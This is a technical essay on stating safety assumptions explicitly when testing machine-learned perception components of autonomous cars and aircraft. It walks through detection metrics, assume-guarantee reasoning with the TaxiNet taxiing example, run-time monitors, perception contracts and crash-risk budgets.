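# Stating Safety Assumptions Explicitly When Evaluating Machine-Learning Components of Autonomous Systems

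## Why a good test score does not show that a system is safe

Engineers now train some parts of autonomous vehicles and aircraft on data instead of programming them. Safety requirements apply to the whole machine, which must not hit a pedestrian, for example, or must crash less often than a stated rate. But engineers test the trained parts, called learned components, separately on labelled sensor recordings, and score them on measures such as the share of pedestrians found. Drawing a conclusion about crashes from such a score requires many assumptions about the traffic, the brakes and the pattern of the component's mistakes. Engineers can leave these assumptions unstated, or they can write them into a formal model, a mathematical description of the vehicle and its surroundings, and derive from it what they must test the component for.

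### From the sensor to the brakes

Perception is the task of working out from sensor data what surrounds the vehicle. A typical perception component is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence value. The typical vehicle architecture in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has eight perception components, for different sensors and detection tasks. A fusion module merges their outputs, and a tracker links the boxes from successive images into moving objects. The planner chooses a speed and a path around those objects, and the controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

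A missed pedestrian can therefore cause a collision only indirectly. The pedestrian is missing from the planner's list of objects, so the planner may compute a path through the spot where the pedestrian is walking. Another sensor or the next image may still put the pedestrian back on the list in time to avoid a collision.

Some misses are certain to happen. The National Academies give several reasons: distant objects and fog make the signal ambiguous, training data have gaps, and training tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Networks also learn coincidental patterns, as when one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. In addition, a learned component has a set of training examples in place of the written functional specification that an ordinary braking routine would have.

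### What the whole vehicle must do

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle starting a left turn when an oncoming car is too close to stop. Engineers list the hazards, judge how likely and how severe each one is, and write system safety requirements to control them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, contains two kinds of requirements. One kind prescribes behaviour. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. The other kind is a rate, for which a footnote gives an indicative criterion of 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added a stricter rule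 for automated valet parking, which must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles on the vehicle's path.

Such requirements apply within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate, for example certain roads, certain weather and perhaps only daylight.

Neither the pedestrian rule nor the fatality rate refers to a detector. This is reasonable because, as *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) explains, engineers can analyse hazards in terms of the vehicle's behaviour without specifying which internal shortcoming would cause the dangerous event. A person in the road is in equal danger whether the camera or the brake fails. But someone still has to break the requirement down into requirements for each part, and this is the hard step for learned components.

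### What a detector's score measures

Testers compare a detector's output with the ground truth, the correct answer, which for images usually means boxes that human annotators have drawn. Any output that differs from the ground truth is a misperception. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, set out the standard counts. A true positive (TP) is an object that the detector found, a false positive (FP) is a reported object that does not exist, and a false negative (FN) is a real object that the detector missed. From these come

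$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

The miss rate is one minus recall. If images contain 100 pedestrians and a detector reports 95, of whom 90 are real, its recall is 0.90, its miss rate is 0.10 and its precision is about 0.95.

A predicted box never fits exactly, so testers need a rule for when it counts as correct. They usually use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area that they cover together, with a threshold that is commonly 0.5 or 0.7. IoU does not distinguish between kinds of error. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that a box 41% too large in both dimensions scores the same 0.5 as a box of the right size shifted by 18% in each. The kind of error can matter on the road. In an example from *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), a predicted box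 falls short of the near side of a nearby obstacle, so the vehicle has less room than its planner computes.

If a detector reports only the objects it is confident about, precision tends to rise and recall falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class of object as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, $AP=\int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this over all classes, and some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds. These averages are meant for ranking algorithms. A vehicle on the road runs its detector in one particular configuration, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that the averages reveal rather little about a detector's absolute performance in a single configuration.

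### Two claims with nothing between them

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with two sample claims from safety-case templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. One claim is that, with 95% confidence, the vehicle has on average at most 89 crashes per million miles. The other is that YOLOv3, an object detector, correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The templates don't connect the two numbers, so a reader cannot calculate one from the other or find out whether raising 87% to 95% would prevent any crashes.

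Bloomfield and colleagues called their sample claims "rather speculative" and used them to show how poorly the usual measures suit a safety argument. The crash figure comes from road-test records with 110 disengagements, occasions when a human driver took over or the system gave up control, in 1.4 million miles. That is about 79 per million miles, so the bound of 89 appears to treat every disengagement as a crash. For conventional vehicles in the United States, they give about 2 crashes per million miles. The traffic-light figure comes from a test on labelled images with a recall of 0.87. Even this measure differs slightly from the claim, since recall is a proportion of traffic lights and the claim is about images.

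A detector's recall does not determine how often it will miss a traffic light in every image, because that also depends on whether its misses are independent. Suppose a detector has a 13% chance of missing a light in any one image, and a car takes ten images of the same light as it approaches a junction. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the light in all ten about once in 700 million approaches ($0.13^{10}\approx 1.4\times10^{-9}$). If instead it fails on certain lights every time and never on the others, it misses the light in all ten on 13% of approaches, assuming the car meets all lights equally often. The recall is the same in both cases, but the risk of missing a light in every image differs by a factor of nearly a hundred million. Even then, a missed red light need not lead to a crash. A vehicle with a map of traffic lights could treat an undetected one as red, as Bloomfield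 and colleagues suggest, and running a red light causes a crash only if something is in the vehicle's path.

### Two detectors with the same recall

Judging whether a system is safe depends largely on information that a test score does not include. In an invented example, the test images contain 1,000 objects, of which 800 are parked cars about 50 m ahead of the vehicle and 200 are pedestrians crossing 30 m ahead.

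| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Parked cars missed (of 800) | 98 | 10 |
| Pedestrians missed (of 200) | 2 | 90 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If each detector also reports 50 objects that do not exist, their precision is the same too. B would probably have a lower mean average precision because it does so badly on one class. But this is luck, since B would score just as low if all the pedestrians it missed were behind a fence.

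Nearly everyone would call A the safer detector. Real tests produce similar cases. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), one rural scene contained only two objects, and hardly any algorithm detected the more distant one. These misses lowered recall and mAP, although the object was irrelevant to safety. mAP can also be too favorable. For one detector on KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, a score weighted for safety was much lower than mAP.

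However, the conclusion that A is safer depends on facts that are not in the test images, such as how hard the vehicle can brake. For its emergency scenarios, the European Commission assumes that an ordinary automated vehicle needs 0.1 s to start braking and 0.3 s to reach its full deceleration of 6 m/s². At 60 km/h, such a vehicle must start to react 1.64 s before impact, or about 27 m away. It has 23 m to spare after missing a parked car at 50 m, but only 3 m after missing a pedestrian at 30 m, so A is safer, as expected. The result changes if the detectors are used on a shuttle bus with standing passengers. For such a vehicle, the Commission assumes a deceleration of only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in. With that deceleration, the bus must react about 60 m away at the same speed. If a parked car blocks its lane, a miss at 50 m already comes too late, so A's 98 misses are no longer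 harmless.

Safety also depends on the pattern of the errors. At ten images per second, the ordinary vehicle's spare 23 m give detector A about 14 more chances to find the parked car. That is plenty if A's misses are scattered, but it doesn't help if A misses a certain kind of vehicle, such as a flatbed trailer, in every image. In the system that Salay and colleagues studied, the tracker loses an object only after nine missed images in a row. If the tracker already has the pedestrian and detector B's misses are independent, the chance that B misses the pedestrian in any given nine consecutive images is $0.45^9$, or about 0.0008. B could well be the safer detector if its misses are scattered and A's are persistent.

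### Three kinds of safety assumption

The facts that decided between A and B are safety assumptions, which are conditions assumed to be true in a safety argument. There are three kinds.

Some assumptions concern the environment and other road users, such as that parked cars stay parked, pedestrians cross at no more than 5 km/h, and the road is dry. The operational design domain (ODD) covers part of this by ruling out snow or motorways, but it does not specify how often a pedestrian steps into the road, which must be known to calculate any crash rate.

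Other assumptions concern everything in the system except the component under test. They cover braking strength, frame rate and the tracker's tolerance for missed images. In their argument, Salay and colleagues explicitly state the broader assumption that all the other components operate as designed.

The remaining assumptions concern how often the component makes errors and whether those errors come in runs. A test on single images can estimate how often errors occur, but it cannot detect runs. Salay and colleagues assume in their main example that errors are independent, but they acknowledge that this fails for unusual-looking cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Bloomfield and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in results from MOT16, a benchmark for tracking people in video. One tracker had a recall of 0.756, so it missed about 24%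 of appearances, and it also lost 21.9% of the people for more than four-fifths of their time in view. If the misses had been scattered, hardly anyone would have been lost for so long. The two figures are close, which suggests that the same people went undetected in image after image. This evidence is indirect and comes from one benchmark, but it suggests that assuming independence would understate the risk.

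### Assumptions, requirements and guarantees

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is supposed to do, has a compact notation for how these statements fit together. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply it to a learned pedestrian detector joined to a simple braking controller:

$$D, S \models R$$

Here R is the requirement (the vehicle avoids pedestrians), S is the specification of what the machine does (it detects pedestrians and brakes), and D is the set of assumptions about the surroundings (pedestrians are visible). The formula means that whenever D and S hold, R holds.

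A requirement is something the engineers must bring about. An assumption is something they rely on but don't bring about, at least not in the part of the system they are working on. A guarantee is what the makers of a component promise if the assumptions hold. The same statement can have different roles for different teams. For example, "the tracker keeps an object through eight missed images" is a guarantee for the team that builds the tracker and an assumption for the team that tests the detector. Engineers can record these roles in contracts, which pair assumptions with guarantees in formal notation.

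Without a written D, evaluators cannot tell whether a failure came from a faulty detector or from using the vehicle outside its intended conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues searched a driving simulator for scenes in which the vehicle failed to brake properly, and found failures with small children and in bad weather. They interpreted failures in extreme fog differently, as a sign that nobody had defined the limits of D carefully enough.

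An assumption is explicit when it is stated so that others can dispute or measure it. Bloomfield and colleagues did this for the 87% claim by adding the condition that the traffic lights in the data set represent those where the vehicle will operate. The argument would have depended on this condition even if they had not stated it, but the condition would have been implicit in the choice of data set. Such a condition can also be badly wrong. They cite a traffic-light detector whose average precision was 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on a Brazilian one.

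Using a metric to judge safety also involves hidden assumptions. Plain recall counts every object equally, so anyone who reads it as a measure of safety assumes that every miss is equally dangerous. Gamerdinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle with a car 50 m behind it that is driving the other way, yet missing either one lowers recall by the same amount.

Some assumptions cannot be checked in advance, even when they are stated explicitly. Many designs include a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Engineers estimate its error rate by testing it on unfamiliar objects they have collected, and the estimate holds only if those objects are representative of the novelties the vehicle will meet later. The National Academies conclude that nobody can test this assumption before the system is in use.

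## Proof: deriving what a perception network must get right

Engineers can use the formula $D, S \models R$ in two ways. They can write down the assumptions D and the specification S and check that the requirement R follows. Or they can leave the perception network's part of S unspecified and calculate what the network must do for R to hold. The second way derives the network's requirement from the safety requirement, rather than from someone's opinion of what good recall is. Computer scientists call this technique assume-guarantee reasoning, and they used it on ordinary software long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

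### Splitting a system in two

The basic statement is a triple $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ of an assumption A, a component M and a property P. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For example, M could be a braking controller, P the property that the vehicle stops before it reaches a pedestrian, and A the assumption that the controller receives a detection of the pedestrian while the pedestrian is at least 30 m away. If M needs no assumption, *true* takes the place of A.

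A simple rule combines two parts of a system, $M_1$ and $M_2$:

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true},\; M_1 \,\|\, M_2,\; P\rangle}$$

The statement below the line follows from the two above it, and $M_1 \| M_2$ stands for the two parts running together. If the controller is safe whenever A holds, and the perception part makes A hold, then the whole system is safe. The two parts can then be analysed separately, with no need to consider pixels when proving the controller safe or brakes when working on the network.

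For the team that builds the network, A is the guarantee in its contract. The other half of the contract is what the network may assume about its own inputs. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes such a contract as

$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

For every input i that meets the assumption A (now an assumption about the input, such as daylight), the output $M_S(i)$ must meet the guarantee G. Burton adds that nobody can prove this for all possible images. Engineers can only infer from tests that the guarantee holds often enough, and their estimate depends on how often each kind of input occurs on the road, which they never know exactly.

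Choosing the guarantee G is also a problem. Burton considers "Detect a pedestrian in the road" too vague. A usable guarantee would specify the distance, how much of the pedestrian may be hidden, and how many wrong answers in a row the system can tolerate.

### The least demanding assumption

Many assumptions make the first premise of the rule true. "The network is never wrong" is enough for any controller that is safe with perfect information, but it is useless as a requirement because no network meets it. A looser assumption is easier to meet, but if it is too loose, it no longer guarantees that the controller is safe.

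The loosest one that still works is the weakest assumption, $A_w$. Its definition is that for any component N,

$$M \,\|\, N \models P \quad \text{if and only if} \quad N \models A_w$$

The "if" means that any network satisfying $A_w$ makes the system safe. The "only if" means that any network violating $A_w$ can bring this particular system into an unsafe state, so a team that tests against $A_w$ will never reject a network for harmless errors. Recall has neither property, as the two detectors with a recall of 0.90 showed.

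### TaxiNet and its two safety properties

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the weakest assumption for an experimental system that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes a camera image of the taxiway and returns the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the line (the heading error). A controller then steers left, steers right or goes straight.

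The industrial partner supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line, since otherwise it leaves the taxiway, and its heading error must not exceed 35 degrees, since a larger error would make it hard to manoeuvre.

The split puts the controller and the motion of the aircraft in $M_1$, and the camera and the network in $M_2$. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled only $M_1$, as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states joined by arrows labelled with events. The coarsest version has three positions (within 2.7 m of the line, or further to the left or right) and three headings (roughly straight ahead, or more than about 11.7 degrees to the left or right), which gives nine combinations. In each step the network outputs one of the nine, the controller picks a command, and the aircraft moves. For instance, a right turn from the centre takes the aircraft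 to the right-hand band, pointing right.

The engineers first checked the model with perfect perception, where every estimate equals the true state. The tool found no way to reach an error. If it had found one, the fault would have been in the controller or the dynamics, and they could have fixed it before thinking about the network.

### Working backward from the error states

Next they assumed the opposite, that the network can output anything at any time. Some runs now end in an error, and an algorithm works backward from those runs to find the estimates that caused the error.

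Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right. It will leave the taxiway if it goes straight and exceed 35 degrees if it turns right. Once the controller has received an estimate that leads to either command, the perception part can no longer prevent the error, because it only observes where the aircraft has gone. So the algorithm also marks the states between that estimate and the error as errors. It works backward to the last estimate for which a different output from the network would have prevented the error, and forbids that estimate in that situation.

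To keep the result safe, the algorithm counts a sequence of events as an error if the same sequence could end either safely or in an error. To keep the result as loose as possible, it places no restriction on sequences that the controller and aircraft never produce. It then deletes the error state, leaving a small transition system that contains exactly the permitted sequences.

Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that the network can be arbitrarily wrong. They acknowledge that a well-trained network would usually do much better, but argue that even accurate networks can fail badly when the light changes or someone manipulates the image. They wanted a guarantee that still holds in those cases.

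### Wrong estimates that do no harm

A transition system is awkward to use for tests on single images, so a second algorithm extracts local specifications from it. Each one lists the estimates that are acceptable for one true state. For the aircraft on the right and pointing right, the specification is

$$(cte^*=2 \wedge he^*=2) \Rightarrow (cte=1 \wedge he=2)\vee(cte=2 \wedge he=0)\vee(cte=2 \wedge he=2)$$

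Stars mark true values. For the cross-track error *cte*, 1 is the centre and 2 is the right-hand band. For the heading error *he*, 0 is straight and 2 is right. Only a left turn is safe here, and the controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates. One of the three is correct. The other two wrongly put the aircraft near the centre line or pointing straight ahead, but the error has no effect because the controller gives the same command. The remaining six estimates lead the aircraft off the taxiway or past 35 degrees.

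More estimates are acceptable in other states. If the aircraft is on the right but points straight ahead, six estimates are acceptable, including one that puts it on the wrong side of the taxiway. If it is at the centre and points straight ahead, all nine are acceptable, because no single command can cause an error from there. These specifications cover only safety, so an aircraft can satisfy them while taxiing 7 m from the centre line.

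Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that a network which meets every local specification also meets the weakest assumption. They also ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from the industrial partner and published how often it confuses one band or heading with another. Their model treats errors in position and heading as separate events, so multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance of each combined estimate:

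| True state of the aircraft | Estimate fully correct | Estimate acceptable under the local specification |
|---|---|---|
| Right of centre, pointing right | 31% | 74% |
| Left of centre, pointing left | 31% | 97% |
| Right of centre, pointing straight | 41% | 88% |
| Left of centre, pointing straight | 22% | 99% |

The first two states are mirror images, and the network is equally accurate in both, but 26% of its estimates are dangerous in the first and only 3% in the second. In both states it often reports the centre band by mistake. On the left it nearly always gets the heading right, so the controller still steers back, but on the right it often gets the heading wrong too. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would start with the state in the last row, where the network is least accurate but almost none of its errors are dangerous.

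### A monitor with seven states

The assumption can also serve as a run-time monitor, a program that watches the network's outputs during operation and stops the system when they violate the assumption. The aircraft doesn't know its true position, which is why it needs the network, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second version of the assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. An assumption based on less information has to be stricter, and for some systems no sequence of estimates would satisfy it.

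For the coarse taxiway model, this version has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. The monitor starts in a state for "centre, pointing straight" and stays there as long as the estimates make the controller go straight. After an estimate that makes the controller turn right, the monitor accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left, and any other estimate triggers an abort.

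The seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. In effect, the monitor works by dead reckoning. It starts from a known position and uses the commands to calculate where the aircraft must be. The monitor can therefore be small, but it depends heavily on the model's assumption that every command has exactly one outcome. If a gust of wind pushes the real aircraft sideways, the monitor's calculated position is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

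The method remains practical on finer grids. With 101 position bands, the network has 303 possible outputs and the model has 92,709 states, but the assumption has only 301 states, and a MacBook Air computed it in about 82 seconds. If the number of states becomes unmanageable in larger systems, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that lead to the same decision. They also expect the approach to extend to models that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, which would address the coarse dynamics, but they did not show this for TaxiNet.

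They then used the error probabilities from the images to calculate how often the monitor would intervene. In the model, the monitored system never violated either safety property. The probability that the monitor had aborted approached 1 as the run became longer for both a less accurate and a more accurate version of the network, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate one. They present this as useful to developers, who can see how restrictive a monitor would be before they install it. A complete safety argument would also have to show that the aircraft can stop safely or hand over to a pilot as often as the monitor aborts.

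*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) relaxes two of these restrictions in a simulated version of the same task. Its model includes a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator changes the effect of a command. Its network outputs a set of possible states, calibrated on test data to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A program called a shield then allows only commands that are safe for every state in the set.

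Choosing a higher probability reduced failures but enlarged the sets, so the shield more often had no command left to allow and the aircraft got stuck. The paper proves a bound on the risk only for perfect perception. If each permitted command carries a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. At λ = 0.1, the strictest setting tested, the bound reaches 96% after 30 steps, which offers little reassurance. The guarantees cover only a fixed number of steps because, over unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often one.

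### The premise that remains unproved

The rule has two premises, and the TaxiNet proof covers only the first. The second is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, proving this is infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They propose testing the network against the local specifications or enforcing the assumption with the monitor. Engineers benefit from knowing exactly what the network has to do, but only testing can give them an idea of how often it does so.

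Research on perception contracts has the same gap. A perception contract assigns to each true state a set of allowed estimates, using continuous quantities instead of a grid. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Correctness means that the vehicle stays safe whichever allowed estimate the controller receives. Conformance means that the real network's estimates always lie in the allowed set. Researchers have proved correctness for systems such as lane keeping, but they check conformance only on data.

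*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies the method to automated landing, explains that engineers can write the contract from a very crude initial estimate of the states the system can reach, then use the contract to prove something much stronger. This convincingly answers the objection that the proof is circular because engineers must know which states are reachable before they can write the contract that limits them.

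Miao and colleagues also tried to repair bad estimates while the car was driving. Their program infers which true states could have produced an estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In simulated cruise control, this prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe, and trips took only 2.8% longer on average. They suspect that in the other 12 the inferred set did not contain the true state, which would mean those failures happened because the condition that nobody had proved did not hold.

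Some researchers are trying to narrow this gap. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) replaces a single limit on the network's error with statistical limits that vary with the vehicle's state, so a large error in one situation does not loosen the limit everywhere. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes the vision network itself in the verification, using a learned model to generate the camera's images. This approach replaces an assumption about the network with one about how realistic the images are. The paper describes its emergency-braking example, in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle, as still open.

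Even a well-tested assumption may fail when conditions change. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split TaxiNet's test images into bright and dark. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They point out that a contract gives no measure of safety once the network violates it, so they calculated probabilities instead (the next section does this for a car). For an aircraft with at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, the worst-case chance of an error within 40 steps was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 31%, which is badly wrong for both conditions. The percentages in the table above also ignore lighting. Watson and colleagues warn against taking their absolute numbers too seriously because the model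 is so coarse, but the difference between light and dark is large enough to matter.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, include this doubt in the guarantee. They verify a model built from data in one environment, then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that the model still applies there. The result has two levels. For example, with 95% confidence that the model is valid in the new environment, the system is safe with at least 99% probability. So far they have tested the method on a synthetic task and on a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill.

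### When perception makes demands on the controller

In TaxiNet the controller places requirements on the network, but a perception component can also place requirements on the controller. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) studies a simulated warehouse robot that must stay 0.40 m away from a worker crossing its path. The robot's perception component guarantees that its data are at most 0.40 s old and that it overstates the worker's distance by at most 0.30 m. This guarantee holds only if the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view, because at higher speeds the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up. Test results for the component therefore apply only to robots whose controllers keep within that limit.

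The missing part here was the controller, and Damera and colleagues computed its requirement with an operation called the contract quotient. If $C_{sys}$ is the contract for the whole robot and $C_{fix}$ the combined contract of the existing parts, then for any contract C

$$C_{fix} \otimes C \preccurlyeq C_{sys} \quad\text{if and only if}\quad C \preccurlyeq C_{sys}/C_{fix}$$

The symbol ⊗ combines two contracts, and ≼ means the contract on the left is at least as strong as the one on the right. The quotient $C_{sys}/C_{fix}$ is therefore the least demanding contract that makes the robot safe, and plays the same role as the weakest assumption. It automatically includes everything the other parts assume about the controller, such as the limit on turning.

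The controller receives only reported distances, so it must add a margin to the 0.40 m. Adding 0.30 m for the perception error and 0.04 m for two small tolerances gives 0.74 m. The robot and the worker also move after each measurement. If the data are 0.40 s old and the next command is 0.05 s away, the robot can cover about 0.23 m at its top speed of 0.5 m/s, and the worker 0.68 m at the assumed 1.5 m/s. The controller must therefore keep a reported distance of about 1.64 m to guarantee an actual distance of 0.40 m.

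Damera and colleagues compared this derived requirement with a simpler one that covered only the robot's task and treated the other components as ideal. Of 384 controller designs, the derived requirement admitted 12, all safe even when the other components were as bad as their contracts allow. The simpler requirement admitted 112, of which 88 were unsafe under those conditions. One of the 88 passed all 30 standard simulations, but in a setting the researchers had searched for, it broke the distance rule in 6 of 22 runs and once came within 0.14 m of the worker.

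However, the derived requirement must have rejected at least 12 safe designs, because the other 24 designs that the simpler requirement admitted were safe. It rejects some safe designs because it has to allow for the worst case in everything that the controller cannot observe.

All these results depend on the contracts still describing the real components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends treating contracts as versioned documents that engineers revise along with the model, the training data and the evidence from operation.

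### Requirements for sequences of images

TaxiNet outputs two numbers per image, whereas an object detector outputs a list of boxes whose length changes as objects appear and disappear. A requirement for a detector therefore has to refer to "every object" and "the same object one second later". Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "within one second". Signal Temporal Logic, the form commonly used for numerical signals, works for speeds and distances but cannot refer to the objects in an image.

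Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic for this purpose. It extends an earlier logic that could refer to detected objects and their classes, and adds geometry, such as whether two boxes overlap. Their first example requires the system to assign a class to each newly detected object within one second, and not to change it until the object disappears. In simplified notation:

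$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall o\,\Big(\mathit{new}(o) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 1\,\mathrm{s}}\,\exists c\;\mathbf{G}\big(\mathit{present}(o) \rightarrow \mathit{class}(o)=c\big)\Big)$$

**G** means "always" and **F** means "at some point within the time limit". A program can check the formula against recorded detector outputs. In a sequence from KITTI, a detector labelled someone as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, which violates the requirement. If that is too strict, engineers can instead require, for example, the right class in four out of five frames. A score that treats each frame separately cannot express either version.

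Some of these checks need no ground truth, such as checking that objects do not jump across the image between frames and that every three-dimensional box contains at least one laser point. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also applied their checks to the human labels in public driving data sets and found inconsistencies. Evaluating the full logic can take a great deal of computation, so they identified a restricted version that a computer can check on recorded data in a reasonable time.

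Checks without ground truth may not reveal objects that the detector misses. A detector that never detects a certain pedestrian still satisfies the class requirement, because the requirement applies only to detected objects. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) notes a related weakness in most such logics, which rely on the labels and boxes that a perception module produces. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid labels. They use a pretrained network to convert each camera image into a vector, and they express "near the obstacle" as a small distance between that vector and the vector of a reference image. This worked well on robot manipulation tasks, but engineers must choose the reference images and calibrate the distance threshold, and both choices are new assumptions.

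Temporal logic also doesn't determine the numbers in a requirement. Hekmatnejad and colleagues chose the one-second limit above as an example and didn't derive it from a calculation like the one for TaxiNet. At 60 km/h, a car travels almost 17 m in one second. In the earlier example, the ordinary vehicle had 23 m to spare for the parked car and 3 m for the pedestrian. If its planner waits until the object is classified, a one-second delay is acceptable for the parked car but far too long for the pedestrian.

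## A worked derivation for a car: from crash probability to missed detections

For the taxiing aircraft, engineers could list the dangerous estimation errors and forbid them. Requirements for road vehicles, however, are often rates, such as a maximum number of crashes per million kilometres, and every known detector misses some cars. Engineers therefore need to know how many cars the detector can miss before the vehicle exceeds its permitted crash rate.

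### Obstacles on a straight road

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, worked this out for a deliberately simple car. It drives at constant speed along a straight, single-lane road where stationary objects occasionally appear. It brakes when its estimate of the distance to the nearest object falls below a threshold, and it hits the object only if every estimate stays above the threshold until it is too late to stop. Therefore

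$$E[\text{collisions per km}] = E[\text{obstacles per km}] \times P(\text{no braking in time})$$

One factor describes the road and the other describes the perception system, so engineers can measure them separately. Suppose the target is less than one collision per 100,000 km. The car meets this target if there is less than one object per 100 km and the perception system fails to trigger the brakes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, because 0.01 × 0.001 = 10<sup>-5</sup> collisions per km. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

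The car gets several distance estimates during an approach. Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the estimates fail together, so they use the failure probability of a single frame for the whole approach.

Even so, the split saves a lot of testing. A target of one collision per million km can be split into limits of one obstacle per 1,000 km and one failure per 1,000 approaches. If the true rates are half these limits, about 16,000 perception samples and 26,500 km of road data give an 80% chance of establishing each limit, with 90% confidence overall. Showing the same by driving alone would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision.

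Redundant sensors can reduce the testing needed in a similar way. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's teaching example, a vehicle brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. The calculated probability that the vehicle fails to brake is 1.1 × 10<sup>-5</sup>. Testing only the complete vehicle would take about 100,000 flawless stops to reach that figure. The reduction depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

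The example of the car on the straight road assumes no tracker, no bad weather and no penalty for false alarms. Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts supplier DENSO, turned the idea into a general template intended for real perception components, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

### Splitting the crash budget

The top claim of an ISCaP argument is

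$$P_C(\mathit{MCrash}) \le \gamma_C$$

C is the perception component and MCrash is a crash caused by its misperceptions. The probability refers to a randomly chosen state, a snapshot of the vehicle and its surroundings. There is one state per frame, so at ten frames per second γ<sub>C</sub> is a probability per tenth of a second of driving. The claim assumes that everything else in the vehicle works as designed, so engineers who expect occasional camera hardware failures have to add that failure rate to the calculation.

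Crashes are too rare and too varied for anyone to test this claim directly, so the template divides them into hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern consists of a driving situation in which some wrong move by the vehicle would lead to a crash, and the sequences of misperceptions that would cause that move. For example, the vehicle may be waiting to turn left while another car approaches. The sequences are those that make the planner treat the road as clear, because the detector either misses the oncoming car for several frames or puts it in the wrong place.

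If the patterns don't overlap, their probabilities add up:

$$\gamma_C \ge \gamma_{res} + \sum_i \gamma_i$$

Salay and colleagues call γ<sub>C</sub> a "risk budget". A company can allow more risk in one situation if it allows less in another. Where two patterns overlap, the engineers define the overlap as a separate pattern.

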